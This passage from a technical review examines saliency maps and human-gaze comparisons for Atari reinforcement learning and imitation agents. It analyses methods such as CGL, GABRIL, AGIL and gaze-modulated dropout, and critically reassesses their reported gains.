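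SARFA scores also depend on the scale of an agent's outputs, because SARFA first turns the outputs into probabilities with a softmax. A DQN agent normally takes the action with the highest output, so multiplying all its outputs by ten would not change its play. But if all the logits in the example were ten times as large, the probability of left would be almost 1 with the ball and still 0.993 without it, and the ball's score would fall from 0.46 to 0.01. This makes SARFA scores hard to compare between agents whose outputs have different ranges.

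Puri and colleagues also mention that removing things cannot show the importance of an empty space, a limit that applies to masking and blurring as well. In Breakout, the important feature may be the gap in the wall, and testing that would require filling it with bricks.

### Attention layers inside the agent

Some researchers build the map into the network. In the agent of Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, everything the decision-making part receives from the screen passes through a narrow attention layer. Convolutional layers turn the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell has a key, a list of numbers for finding it, and a value, a list of numbers with its content. A recurrent network issues four queries. For each query q, the layer computes

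A(i, j) = exp(q · K(i, j)) / Σ exp(q · K(i′, j′)) and answer = Σ A(i, j) V(i, j),

where K and V are the keys and values. The weights A add up to 1 and form the attention map. The recurrent network receives only the four answers and its own queries, along with the previous action and reward.

Across 57 games, Mott and colleagues' attention agent reached a median of 407 percent of the human score, compared with 285 percent for a similar agent without the attention layer. In Breakout, the agent's attention map first spreads around the ball and then narrows to a line in its path, which they call a "trip wire". When the ball crosses the line, the agent moves towards it.

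They also tested whether the dark areas matter by setting every weight below a tenth of the highest to zero and having the agent play Breakout, Ms. Pacman, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Its scores stayed broadly the same, which is good evidence that most of the information comes through the bright cells. The test doesn't show what that information is. The cells come from layers that combine neighbouring pixels and retain information from earlier frames, so a bright cell may contain information about something that is no longer there.

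The attention map also does not show what the agent does with the information, so Mott and colleagues used the blurring method to find out. In a Ms. Pacman frame, one query's attention map matched the regions that affected the choice of action, and another's matched those that affected the estimate of future score.

In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) made a smaller change, inserting a module between the convolutional and fully connected layers that multiplies each cell of the convolutional output by a positive weight. The basic version averaged 624 points in Breakout, compared with 618 without the module. Its maps are coarse because each cell covers a large patch of the screen. A second version with smaller patches gives much crisper maps but scored 532 in Breakout and 866 in BeamRider, where the original network scored 6,949.

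These weights don't have to add up to 1, and the next layer can compensate for them. A cell with a weight of 0.1 has as much influence as one with a weight of 1 if the connections that follow it are ten times as strong. Nikulin and colleagues note that if all the module's own parameters were zero, every cell would get the same weight, ln 2 (about 0.69). The map would then be uniform, although the network could still play.

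The crisp version's map highlighted the end of a Breakout tunnel as soon as the tunnel was complete. Nikulin and colleagues inferred that the agent valued shooting the ball through it. The basic version's map stayed bright at the top of the screen even after the ball had moved elsewhere. They suggested that this agent had no concept of a tunnel and just aimed where it had already hit bricks, but the maps alone don't establish either interpretation.

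Saulières distinguishes intrinsic explanations, where a person can read the policy itself (for example, as a set of rules), from post-hoc explanations, which researchers produce after training. Agents with attention layers fall somewhere in between, because the attention map is part of the computation but the layers after it are as opaque as in any other network.

### Following relevance through training

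Readers can easily invent an explanation for a saliency map of a single frame. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) instead took measurements over whole training runs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) had already tracked the relevance of objects in Breakout for DQN agents in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. Beylier and colleagues extended the idea to Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman, and to four reinforcement learning algorithms: A2C and PPO, which train a policy directly, and DQN and QR-DQN, which learn to estimate the future score after each action. They used ten agents for each combination of game and algorithm, all with the same convolutional layers.

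For each game, Beylier and colleagues labelled the pixels of every object in 50 inputs. At regular points in training, they ran relevance propagation on these inputs, added up the relevance of each object's pixels and averaged the results. This gives each object a share of the total relevance, such as 20 percent for the bricks. An "attention trajectory" is how these shares change during training.

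In Breakout, agents trained with all four algorithms showed the same early changes. Before their scores had noticeably improved, the share of saliency on the bricks and score display fell, and the share on the ball and paddle rose. The bricks' share then climbed to about 60 percent in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed around 20 percent in A2C and PPO agents. The profiles also differed by algorithm in the other games. On a scale from 0 (no separation between the algorithms) to 1 (complete separation), the results ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pacman.

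The size of the wall of bricks can't explain the difference between the agents. Adding up pixels favours large objects, but all the agents received the same 50 inputs. A more serious alternative explanation is that DQN estimates future points, and breaking bricks earns points. The bricks could therefore raise or lower its estimates for all actions together without affecting which action it chooses.

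A test of the agents' play makes that explanation unlikely. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. An equal shift in all the estimates would not have changed the agents' actions, so the bricks must have influenced which actions the agents chose.

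The difference comes partly from the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which DQN and QR-DQN agents learn repeatedly. With small buffers, the bricks' share stayed near 25 percent, and DQN agents coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect on QR-DQN agents was weaker. None of these agents learned from human play, but the result matters for imitation because differences in training can make agents with the same convolutional layers depend on different objects in the same game. A map of a reinforcement learning agent is therefore a poor guide to which objects an imitator depends on.

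In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, the agents still gave that ball some relevance. In 100 test trials where they had to choose between the two balls, they mostly went for the one given more relevance, but they sometimes chased the unrewarded one.

Beylier and colleagues repeated the main analyses with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring. All the methods gave the bricks a large share of the total in DQN and QR-DQN agents, but the size of that share varied. In A2C and PPO agents, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods, possibly because relevance from the ball and the score display spilled over into the wall. In the custom Pong games, the three alternative methods placed more than 60 percent of the total on the background, while relevance propagation placed most of it on the objects. Beylier and colleagues consider this an advantage of relevance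 propagation. Maps that focus on objects are easier to summarise by object, but they are not necessarily more accurate, because a network may also respond to the background.

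## Human gaze as a yardstick and as a training signal

Different saliency methods can produce different maps for the same network, and none of them shows whether the network responds to the right things. Recorded human gaze gives researchers an external reference for comparison. If good players look at the ball and an agent's map is dark there, the agent may be overlooking it. Researchers also use gaze during training to make a network focus on the places where people looked. Both uses need a measure of how much two maps differ, and the results depend heavily on the choice of measure.

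### The KL divergence between a gaze map and an agent's map

Saran and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They scale both maps to sum to 1 and compute

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[(P(x) + ε) / (Q(x) + ε)],

where P(x) is the value of the gaze map at pixel x, Q(x) is the value of the agent's map, and the sum runs over all pixels. The constant ε, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, keeps the fraction finite when Q(x) is 0. Identical maps score 0, and higher values mean a worse match.

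A pixel that nobody looked at adds nothing to the sum, however bright it is on the agent's map, because P(x) multiplies each term. But a pixel that people looked at adds a lot if the agent's map is dark there, because the logarithm grows as Q(x) approaches 0. Suppose a player's gaze is 80 percent on the ball and 20 percent on the paddle. An agent's map that keeps these proportions but puts a quarter of its total on the bricks scores 0.29. A map with 99.9 percent on the ball and 0.1 percent on the paddle scores 0.88, and a map with everything on the ball scores 6.7.

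Players may also use things they don't look at, so Saran and colleagues chose a measure that penalizes a saliency map for missing regions the players looked at, but not for highlighting others.

A side effect is that vague maps do well on KL divergence. In *AGIL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) compared recorded gaze with two simple maps, one marking movement and the other marking pixels that stand out by colour, brightness or orientation. In Breakout, the motion map had a correlation of 0.205 with gaze, and the other map had practically none (−0.009). But the motion map had the worse KL divergence, 13.1 against 4.4, probably because it is close to 0 wherever nothing moves, so every look at a still object adds a lot to the divergence.

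Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) analysed eight such measures in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* and recommended the KL divergence for maps meant as probability distributions. A predicted gaze map is meant that way, but a blur map consists of the squared changes in a network's output when parts of the image are blurred, which researchers scale to sum to 1. Suppose a player looks equally at two objects, and blurring one changes the logits 13 times as much as blurring the other. For the same network, the KL divergence is 0.66 if the map shows the changes themselves and 1.9 if it shows their squares.

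### Six agents and six games

Saran and colleagues trained a PPO agent on each of six games and took 100 frames from each agent's play. For every frame, they made a blur map and a gaze map predicting where a person would look. They then compared each game's gaze maps with the blur maps of all six agents. The table gives the average KL divergences, with the agents ordered by how well their blur maps match gaze from the other games.

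| Gaze in | Ms. Pac-Man agent | Asterix agent | Centipede agent | Seaquest agent | Breakout agent | Phoenix agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.78 | 4.53 | 5.49 | 5.92 | 6.46 | 13.34 |
| Asterix | 3.13 | 1.72 | 4.64 | 6.34 | 6.97 | 14.61 |
| Centipede | 3.34 | 4.43 | 1.86 | 5.71 | 6.40 | 9.86 |
| Seaquest | 3.51 | 5.07 | 5.97 | 3.03 | 7.70 | 14.10 |
| Breakout | 3.80 | 5.26 | 4.94 | 5.57 | 2.09 | 11.13 |
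| Phoenix | 3.59 | 4.29 | 5.19 | 6.49 | 10.75 | 3.55 |

The same-game values run from 1.72 to 3.55, and each is the lowest in its row. Saran and colleagues conclude that human gaze and an agent's attention are most similar when both come from the same game. In Phoenix, however, gaze matches the Phoenix agent's maps (3.55) barely better than the Ms. Pac-Man agent's maps (3.59).

This near tie probably reflects how spread out the two agents' maps are. As one would expect, values are low throughout the Ms. Pac-Man column, where the maps cover much of the screen, and high throughout the Phoenix column, where the maps are almost black in most places. Comparing values within a column removes this difference because they all come from the same agent. The same-game value is also the lowest in every column, and the next lowest in the Phoenix column is 9.86.

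Even so, maps from other games are an easy baseline to beat. Saran and colleagues treat them as equivalent to random maps, and their average of 6.6 is indeed close to the 6.2 that Zhang, Liu and colleagues give for random predictions. But a completely uniform map, which contains no information at all, does better than that. Against a single fixation blurred by one degree, it scores

ln 7,056 − ln(2πe · 1.9 · 2.9) ≈ 4.3,

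where 7,056 is the number of pixels and 1.9 and 2.9 are the horizontal and vertical widths of the blurred spot in pixels. Of the 30 cross-game values in the table, 24 are worse than this.

A uniform map would probably do even better against the predicted gaze maps that Saran and colleagues used, because these cover more of the screen than one fixation. If the gaze network's probabilities are about right, the uniform map's figure drops by the network's average error, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues put at 1.3 in Breakout and 1.4 in Seaquest, leaving about 3. The agents for Asterix, Breakout, Centipede and Ms. Pac-Man clearly beat this estimate, but the Seaquest and Phoenix agents do not.

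### Baselines from the same game

An agent's map could also score well in the cross-game comparison only because it is bright in the part of the screen where its game usually takes place. Showing that the map follows play from moment to moment requires comparing it with gaze from other moments of the same game.

Nikulin and colleagues compared the maps from their built-in attention modules with recorded human gaze on frames that people had played. One of their measures, the shuffled AUC, is roughly the chance that a frame's map is brighter where the player looked in that frame than where players looked in other frames. A map that always marks the middle of the screen scores about 0.5, the same as guessing.

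The basic version of Nikulin and colleagues' agent scored 0.53 in Breakout and Enduro, 0.52 in Ms. Pac-Man, 0.45 in Seaquest and 0.66 in Space Invaders. The version with crisper maps scored 0.70 in Breakout and 0.69 in Seaquest but only 0.42 in Space Invaders. They correctly write that none of their models is a clear winner. They also write that all of them do better than random, but several of their values are at or below chance.

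In Enduro, a racing game, the basic version's shuffled AUC of 0.53 suggests that its map mostly marks where players usually look. Without the shuffled baseline, the map would seem to agree well with human gaze, because it was on average 1.59 standard deviations brighter at the pixels where people looked than on the rest of the screen.

*Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (Krauss and Yairi, 2025) uses a fixed spot in the centre of the screen as its baseline. Krauss and Yairi trained one network to select a small share of the cells in a 21 by 21 grid, and a second network to predict the player's next action from those cells. They did this once with human games and once with games played by reinforcement learning agents. Their alignment score is the share of predicted gaze that falls on the selected cells, divided by the share of the screen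 those cells cover, so a random selection scores 1.

Averaged over six games, the score was 3.75 for cells selected from human play, 3.25 for cells selected from agents' play and 2.92 for the central spot. With only six games, the human cells' lead is not statistically significant over either the agent cells (p = 0.065) or the central spot (p = 0.159). In Enduro, the central spot scored 5.05 and the human cells 3.36.

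The same problem arises in driving. In *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that a fixed central blob had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.80 with a driver's recorded gaze on five simulated tracks. Their trained gaze network reached 0.81 to 0.87. On one track the correlations were almost equal (0.80 and 0.81), but the KL divergences still differed clearly, at 1.95 for the blob and 0.88 for the network.

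### How agreement with gaze changes as agents learn

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, followed PPO agents through training in Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest. For each game, they took 100 frames from a trained agent's play, predicted where a person would look, and made blur maps of the same frames with networks saved at different points in training. They trained 540 agents in all, varying the random seed and one setting of the algorithm. Agents that differed only in their seed had very similar maps, with an average correlation of 0.924.

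The agents' maps had a correlation of 0.170 with the gaze maps before training and 0.320 after. Even a random network should show some agreement, because blurring changes only places with some detail and people tend to look at objects rather than empty background. The correlation after training is less low than it sounds, because people also differ from each other. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a gaze network on one player and tested it on another, its predictions had a correlation of 0.387 with the recorded gaze, compared with 0.478 for the player it was trained on. The two studies share only four games and compare different kinds of maps, so this is only a rough guide to what an agent could reach.

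Guo and colleagues also found that agreement with gaze rose with the game score. The correlation between agreement and score, averaged over the games, was 0.813 when they measured agreement by correlation and 0.790 when they used the KL divergence. These averages exclude Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents never scored. They report that the relationship is significant in every game, but their appendix gives p = 0.054 for Breakout and p = 0.056 for Frostbite on the KL measure.

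These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Each game contributes ten points from one training run, during which the score mostly rises, so anything else that rises will correlate with it. In Breakout, agreement with a simple motion map correlated with the score almost as well as agreement with gaze did (0.641 and 0.664). The motion map's average correlation was much lower, at 0.404, so gaze probably carries extra information. But the correlation doesn't show that responding to the right places made the agents play better.

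Comparing finished agents avoids part of this problem. Guo and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.631 across five games between score and agreement with gaze for agents trained with six other algorithms, including DQN and A2C. Nikulin and colleagues' results fit this pattern less well, since their crisp version agreed better with gaze in Breakout than their basic version but scored fewer points.

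Guo and colleagues varied the algorithm's discount factor γ, which determines how much an agent values later rewards. A reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, so a reward 20 steps away counts 12 percent as much with γ = 0.9, 82 percent with the default 0.99 and 99.8 percent with 0.9999. Agents trained with 0.9 had the most human-like maps overall. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, these agents responded to an approaching enemy, while agents with higher values of γ also responded to the oxygen bar at the bottom of the screen. The 0.9 agents also scored 15 percent higher than the default agents in Seaquest and 18 percent higher in Ms. Pac-Man.

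Guo and colleagues then used human gaze to diagnose mistakes, looking at frames just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' saliency maps matched gaze less closely than usual in these frames, which the researchers interpret as a failure to notice the important objects. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps matched gaze more closely than usual, so the researchers infer that the agents had noticed the danger but chose the wrong action.

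The second inference is shaky. Just before a collision, the enemy is next to the player's character, so a person's gaze and an agent's response are both likely to fall in a smaller area. Agreement could rise for that reason alone, whatever caused the mistake. Comparing these frames with equally dangerous ones that the agent survived would be a better test.

### What players use without looking at it

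A gaze map leaves out covert attention. In Enduro, people look at the distant road and sometimes at oncoming cars. They rarely look at their own car, but they need to know where it is to steer, so they see it at the edge of their vision or remember its position. The cells that Krauss and Yairi's network selected from human play included the player's car.

Memory also makes the result for the discount factor harder to interpret. A human Seaquest player has to know how much oxygen is left but only needs to glance at the oxygen bar now and then, so the gaze map is dark there in most frames. An agent without memory has to read the oxygen level from the current frames every time, so its saliency map may be bright at the bar throughout. The agent would then score as less human-like on the gaze measure, even though it uses the same information as the player.

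Krauss and Yairi tested whether the places where people look contain enough information to play the game. They trained reinforcement learning agents whose network received only some of the cells. Agents limited to the 16 percent of cells with the highest predicted gaze learned poorly in all six games, even though the gaze maps covered about three seconds of looking. Agents using a mask of the same average strength that had been trained to predict human actions did about as well as agents that received all the cells. Their relative score was 1.10, where 1 is the score of the unrestricted agents, and the difference was not significant.

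This is good evidence against removing everything outside the gaze map, but weaker evidence about human attention, because a network trained to predict actions will select any cell that helps, including cells the player never noticed. Krauss and Yairi acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these cells from ones the player attended to covertly.

Maps averaged over time also lose the order in which a player looks at things. *CR-Eyes* (Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that sees only one patch of a 5 by 5 grid at a time, remembers the last four patches, and must choose where to look as well as what to do. In the early part of Seaquest, the agent's average map closely resembled the human one, but the order in which it looked at patches did not match human sequences. In one scene from Asterix, it kept looking at an empty part of the screen while its character was in the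 opposite corner. The paper concludes that saliency maps alone are not enough to evaluate how an agent samples the screen.

### The coverage-based gaze loss

Saran and colleagues took the similarity between trained agents and human gaze as a reason to train imitators towards gaze. Their coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) applies the KL divergence to the network's last convolutional layer:

1. Collapse the layer's feature maps A(1), A(2) and so on into a single map by taking a weighted sum in each cell: f(i, j) = Σ w(k) · A(k, i, j).
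2. Apply a softmax over all cells, so that the map sums to 1: f′(i, j) = exp f(i, j) / Σ exp f(m, n).
3. Compute the KL divergence from the gaze map g to this map: CGL = Σ g(i, j) · ln[g(i, j) / f′(i, j)], again with a tiny ε in the fraction.
4. Add the result to the imitation loss. For behavioural cloning, the loss for one frame is −(1 − α) · ln P(a | s) + α · CGL.

The weight α sets the balance between copying the player's actions and matching the player's gaze. Saran and colleagues searched for the best value between 0.01 and 0.9 for behavioural cloning, and between 0.001 and 0.9 for BCO and T-REX. In T-REX, they add the gaze loss for every state in both snippets that the reward network compares.

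For BCO and T-REX, Saran and colleagues enlarge the network's 7 by 7 map to 84 by 84 to compare it with human gaze. The enlarged map is too coarse to match a gaze spot a few pixels wide, so some of the loss always remains.

CGL is lowest when the network's map equals the gaze map exactly, so it indirectly penalises activation in places where the player didn't look. Cells without gaze contribute no term of their own, but the softmax makes the whole map sum to 1, so whatever share they take is missing from the cells with gaze. Saran and colleagues say instead that CGL does not penalise such activation, and they contrast it with a stricter loss that would make a network match the proportions of human gaze.

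Take four cells with a gaze map of (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) and a network map of (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1). The network covers both of the cells that the player looked at, in the right proportion, but puts half of its total elsewhere. The loss is

0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.4) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.1) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

If the network moved that half onto the first two cells in the same proportion, the loss would fall to 0. More generally, a map that puts a share u on cells without gaze has a loss of at least −ln(1 − u).

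The gradient shows the same thing. Ignoring ε, the derivative of the loss with respect to f(i, j) is f′(i, j) − g(i, j), which is −0.4, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 for the four cells. Training therefore pushes the third cell down just as hard as it pushes the first cell up.

Two things soften the effect. First, the loss is higher for missing a region than for adding one. A network that puts a fifth of its map on a cell without gaze can have a loss as low as 0.22, while one that puts almost none of its map on the paddle in the earlier example has a loss of 0.88. Second, the softmax depends only on differences between activations. If f is 105 in one cell and 100 in another, the first gets 148 times as large a share, although its activation is only 5 percent higher. A cell that looks black on the softmax map can therefore still pass a lot of information to the later layers. CGL may leave such information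 available, as Saran and colleagues intended, even though it penalizes activation there.

### GABRIL

GABRIL, by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, openly asks for low activation where people didn't look. Instead of learning weights for collapsing the layer, it trains the activation map itself, which is the softmax of the average absolute activations, enlarged to the size of the frame. The training loss is

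L = L(BC) + λ · (1/M) Σ (f′(x) − g(x))²,

where L(BC) is the usual behavioural cloning loss, M is the number of pixels, f′ is the enlarged map and g is the gaze map. In the Atari experiments λ is 10.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues pool gaze points from past and future frames into one gaze map. They draw wider spots for gaze points from more distant frames because objects move. With their Atari settings, this has almost no effect, since a spot from three frames away is only 3 percent wider.

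Squared error penalises missed and extra regions equally, so a cell that is 0.1 too low adds as much to the loss as one that is 0.1 too high. The two maps, as the paper describes them, are also on different scales. The gaze map peaks at 1, while the network's map sums to 1 before it is enlarged, so they usually can't match exactly. For a gaze map of (1, 0.25, 0, 0), the network map with the smallest error is (0.875, 0.125, 0, 0). The ratio between the first two cells is then 7 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, so the loss favours maps that are more concentrated than the player's gaze.

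Banayeeanzade and colleagues support the method with a proposition about robustness. Let t stand for everything in the game that should not determine the action, including misleading cues. They assume that changing t does not change where the expert looks. They split the policy into an encoder ψ, which turns the frame o into features, and a final part that maps the features to an action. Suppose the gaze map is g = φ(ψ(o)), where φ is invertible, so that the gaze map also determines the features. Then the action depends on the frame only through the gaze map. Since t doesn't affect gaze, it can't affect the action either.

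The proof is correct, but it applies to an agent that knows only where the expert looked. Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that experts get distracted and that a good agent needs more than gaze, so φ will not be invertible in practice. They also note that an agent that always takes the same action would count as robust.

Because GABRIL averages its feature maps, a misleading cue could reach the later layers without affecting the gaze loss. Suppose two feature maps have activations of 3 and 1 in some cell when the cue says "left", and 1 and 3 when it says "right". The average is 2 both times, so GABRIL's map and its gaze loss stay the same, but the later layers can still tell the two cases apart. The proposition therefore motivates the method, but experiments are needed to determine whether GABRIL makes agents more robust.

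### Methods that need a gaze map during play

CGL and GABRIL use gaze only during training, whereas AGIL (attention guided imitation learning) makes gaze part of the agent's input. Zhang, Liu and colleagues first train a gaze network, then multiply the current frame by the predicted gaze map, pixel by pixel, which darkens everything outside the predicted gaze. The policy network has two sets of convolutional layers, one for this masked frame and one for the original, and averages their outputs. The original frame retains things that a player remembers or sees without looking directly at them.

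AGIL predicted people's actions more accurately than an ordinary network, scoring 70.6 percent against 54.6 in Ms. Pac-Man and 61.6 percent against 46.0 in Seaquest. Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain that gaze shows which of several identical enemies the player is dealing with. The mask may also help by giving the policy network information about motion that it could not get from its own input, since it receives a single frame while the gaze network receives four frames and a map of movement.

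Chen and colleagues developed gaze-modulated dropout for driving. Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, with the same probability everywhere, so that a network doesn't rely too much on any one of them. In the gaze version, the probability of keeping a unit depends on the gaze map:

1. Resize the gaze map to fit the layer and rescale its values to run from 1 − d to 1, where d is the highest dropout probability.
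2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each position.
3. Keep the features at that position if the number is below the rescaled gaze value, and set them to zero otherwise.

Chen and colleagues apply this after the first two convolutional layers, with d = 0.7. Features at the peak of the gaze map are always kept, while those far from it are kept 30 percent of the time.

During driving, the network multiplies the features by the rescaled gaze map, because random switching would make the steering erratic. Far from the gaze, this leaves 30 percent of the signal after the first layer and roughly 9 percent after the second. Chen and colleagues note that they can't remove the module for driving, because the network has learned to work with it. On unfamiliar tracks, the steering error was 23.5 percent lower with predicted gaze than with ordinary dropout. A fixed central blob did less well than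 gaze, so the benefit did not come only from favouring the middle of the picture.

*Utilizing Eye Gaze to Enhance the Generalization of Imitation Networks* (2019) compares this method with a simpler one, which stacks the original image and a gaze-weighted copy as input to one network. The simpler method also needs a gaze map whenever the agent acts.

| Method | How gaze enters | Gaze map needed during play |
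|---|---|---|
| CGL | KL divergence between the gaze map and the last layer's map | no |
| GABRIL | squared error between the gaze map and the last layer's map | no |
| AGIL | second input, with the frame multiplied by predicted gaze | yes |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | multiplies features in the first two layers | yes |

The last column also affects how researchers should make a saliency map. With AGIL or gaze-modulated dropout, blurring the ball changes the frame and may also change the predicted gaze map, and therefore what reaches the policy. To make a blur map of the whole agent, researchers have to rerun the gaze network for every blurred frame. If they keep the gaze map fixed, the result describes only the policy network and leaves out any influence the ball has through the predicted gaze.

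## What saliency maps show after training with gaze

A gaze loss acts on one layer of a network and does not necessarily change what the network's output depends on or improve the agent's play. Saran and colleagues published maps for a BCO network in Breakout and for T-REX reward networks in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. They also published scores for 20 games, so readers can compare the maps with how well the agents played.

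### The maps with and without the gaze loss

Saran and colleagues show activation maps of the BCO network's last convolutional layer for one stack of Breakout frames. The map from the network trained with CGL covers the area where the gaze falls, which the ordinary network's map misses. As they acknowledge, this confirms only that the loss had its intended effect on that layer.

The T-REX maps are better evidence because they are blur maps of the whole network, and CGL does not force the layers after the trained one to use its activity. In Breakout, the ball is bright on the map of the network trained with CGL and dark on the map of the network trained without it. In Ms. Pac-Man, the gaze map has two bright areas, but the network trained with CGL responds to only one of them. Saran and colleagues present this as a failure of the method.

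Each of these comparisons uses a single frame rather than a statistic over many frames. The two games are also atypical. With 30 minutes of demonstrations, Breakout had the third-largest percentage gain from CGL, and Ms. Pac-Man was the only game whose score fell. The gaze maps are predicted, not recorded.

The T-REX maps describe the reward network, not the PPO agent that plays the game. The agent trained on the ordinary reward network averaged 46 points in Breakout, which a player can hardly score without returning the ball many times. The agent therefore probably responded to the ball, even though the reward network's map was dark at the ball's position.

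### A measurement that would settle the question

A larger comparison is needed to find out whether CGL makes imitators respond to the places where people look. It would be best to start with behavioural cloning, where the network that learns from gaze also plays the game.

1. Set aside whole recording sessions for testing. Krauss and Yairi split their data by individual transitions and warn that frames near a boundary can then contribute to both the training and the test set.
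2. Train ten networks with CGL and ten without it, on the same demonstrations and with different random seeds. Choose the weight of the gaze loss on sessions that are not part of the test.
3. Make blur maps of all 20 networks for several hundred test frames, and compare them with the recorded gaze, using the KL divergence and the shuffled AUC.
4. Average the results for each network, then compare the ten averages with CGL to the ten without.

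The last step treats each network as one observation, because a thousand frames from one network describe only that network. A third group, trained with gaze maps from the wrong frames, would show whether the networks learn where people look in each situation or just where they usually look. For T-REX, researchers would also need maps of the PPO agents.

*Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025) makes this kind of comparison outside Atari, for vision-language models that interpret first-person video. Of the ten image patches that received the most attention in test images, 42 percent fell within the area of human gaze for the ordinary model and 68 percent for the one trained with gaze. The training directly targets these attention weights, so the result shows that the trained pattern carries over to new images. It doesn't show that the model's answers depend more on those patches.

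### The maps beside the scores

The table sets the three maps from Saran and colleagues beside the average scores for the same game and method.

| Map after training with CGL | Demonstrations | Score without CGL | Score with CGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCO, Breakout: gazed area active | 15 minutes | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| | 300 minutes | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| T-REX, Breakout: ball bright | 30 minutes | 46 | 387 |
| | 300 minutes | 53 | 438 |
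| T-REX, Ms. Pac-Man: one of two gazed areas bright | 30 minutes | 967 | 577 |
| | 300 minutes | 314 | 527 |

The BCO agent barely scores in Breakout. A brick in the lowest rows is worth one point, so even the better of the two agents trained with CGL hits less than one brick per game. This is probably because BCO's action labels are inaccurate, and a layer that is active at the ball can't correct them.

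In Breakout, the T-REX scores are consistent with the saliency maps. CGL raised the score about eightfold with either amount of data, and the reward network came to respond to the ball. A reward that depends on the ball could teach the agent to keep it in play. But the gaze loss also changes the network in other ways, and one pair of maps can't show which change raised the score.

The Ms. Pac-Man scores are harder to explain. Saran and colleagues say the CGL agent does not outperform ordinary T-REX in this game, but that is true only with 30 minutes of demonstrations. With 300 minutes, CGL raised the score from 314 to 527, still far below the 967 that ordinary T-REX reached with 30 minutes. A saliency map of the CGL network trained on 300 minutes would test whether the network did badly because it missed the second gazed area. If so, the map should cover more of that area.

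Saran and colleagues also point out that imitators trained with gaze start to match DQN, scoring 438 points in Breakout against DQN's 386. They note that DQN trained on 200 million samples and the imitators on at most 360,000, but the second figure counts only the human recordings. A T-REX agent also plays for millions of frames to learn from its reward network, so the comparison greatly understates its training.

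### How large the gains are

With 15 minutes of demonstrations, CGL improved behavioural cloning scores in 19 of 20 games, and the average gain across all 20 was 95.1 percent. More than half of that average comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where the score rose from 100 to 1,200. Without this game, the average gain is about 42 percent. The median gain across all 20 is 47 percent. With 300 minutes, CGL improved scores in all 20 games, by 86.2 percent on average.

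The T-REX average depends even more on single games. With 30 minutes of data, CGL raised scores by 390 percent on average, but the median gain was 71 percent. Frostbite contributes most to that average, because a rise from 1 point to 37 counts as 3,567 percent. With 300 minutes, the average gain was 374 percent and the median 36 percent. But these figures leave out games where the ordinary agent scored zero and the CGL agent did not, such as Seaquest, where CGL raised the score from 0 to 759 with 30 minutes of data.

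The comparison also favours CGL because Saran and colleagues tried seven values of its weight α, while ordinary behavioural cloning has no such setting. If CGL had no effect and they kept the best of seven training runs for each game, that run would still beat a single ordinary run seven times out of eight, or in 17.5 of 20 games on average. Improvements in 19 and 20 games are therefore weaker evidence for CGL than they seem.

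The size of the gains is better evidence. If scores vary between runs along a bell curve, the best of seven runs is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. Selection alone could then explain a typical gain of 47 percent only if the standard deviation between runs were about a third of the mean score. Variation that large would be a lot, but it is possible, since ordinary behavioural cloning in Alien scored 1,575 with 15 minutes of demonstrations and only 694 with 300 minutes. The standard errors that Saran and colleagues report describe variation over 30 games played by a trained agent, so they don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

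### The 2025 rerun

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested CGL again when they introduced GABRIL. They recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 games and trained eight networks per method and game, each with a different seed. Each network then played its game 100 times. CGL scored on average 1.4 percent higher than behavioural cloning, with a median gain of 0.1 percent. GABRIL scored on average 13.0 percent higher than behavioural cloning, with a median gain of 8.8 percent. CGL outscored behavioural cloning in 9 of the 15 games, and GABRIL did so in 12.

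CGL did much worse in the rerun than in 2021, even on the eleven games that appear in both studies. On those games, its average gain was 45 percent with 15 minutes of the original data and 70 percent with 300 minutes, but 2 percent in the rerun. The choice of games therefore does not explain the drop, but the studies differ in many other ways.

| | Saran and colleagues | Banayeeanzade and colleagues |
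|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations per game | 15 or 300 minutes from Atari-HEAD | about 77 minutes on average, newly recorded |
| Speed of play | game waits for a key at every frame; at most 20 frames a second | 10 to 20 frames a second |
| Selection of demonstrations | all sessions, or one chosen session | no episodes with distracted or suboptimal play |
| Gaze | predicted by a network | recorded by an eye tracker |
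| Emulator | default settings | 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action |
| Tuning | weight of the gaze loss | learning rate, number of stacked frames and loss weights, for all methods |
| Evaluation | 30 games per result | 8 networks, 100 games each |

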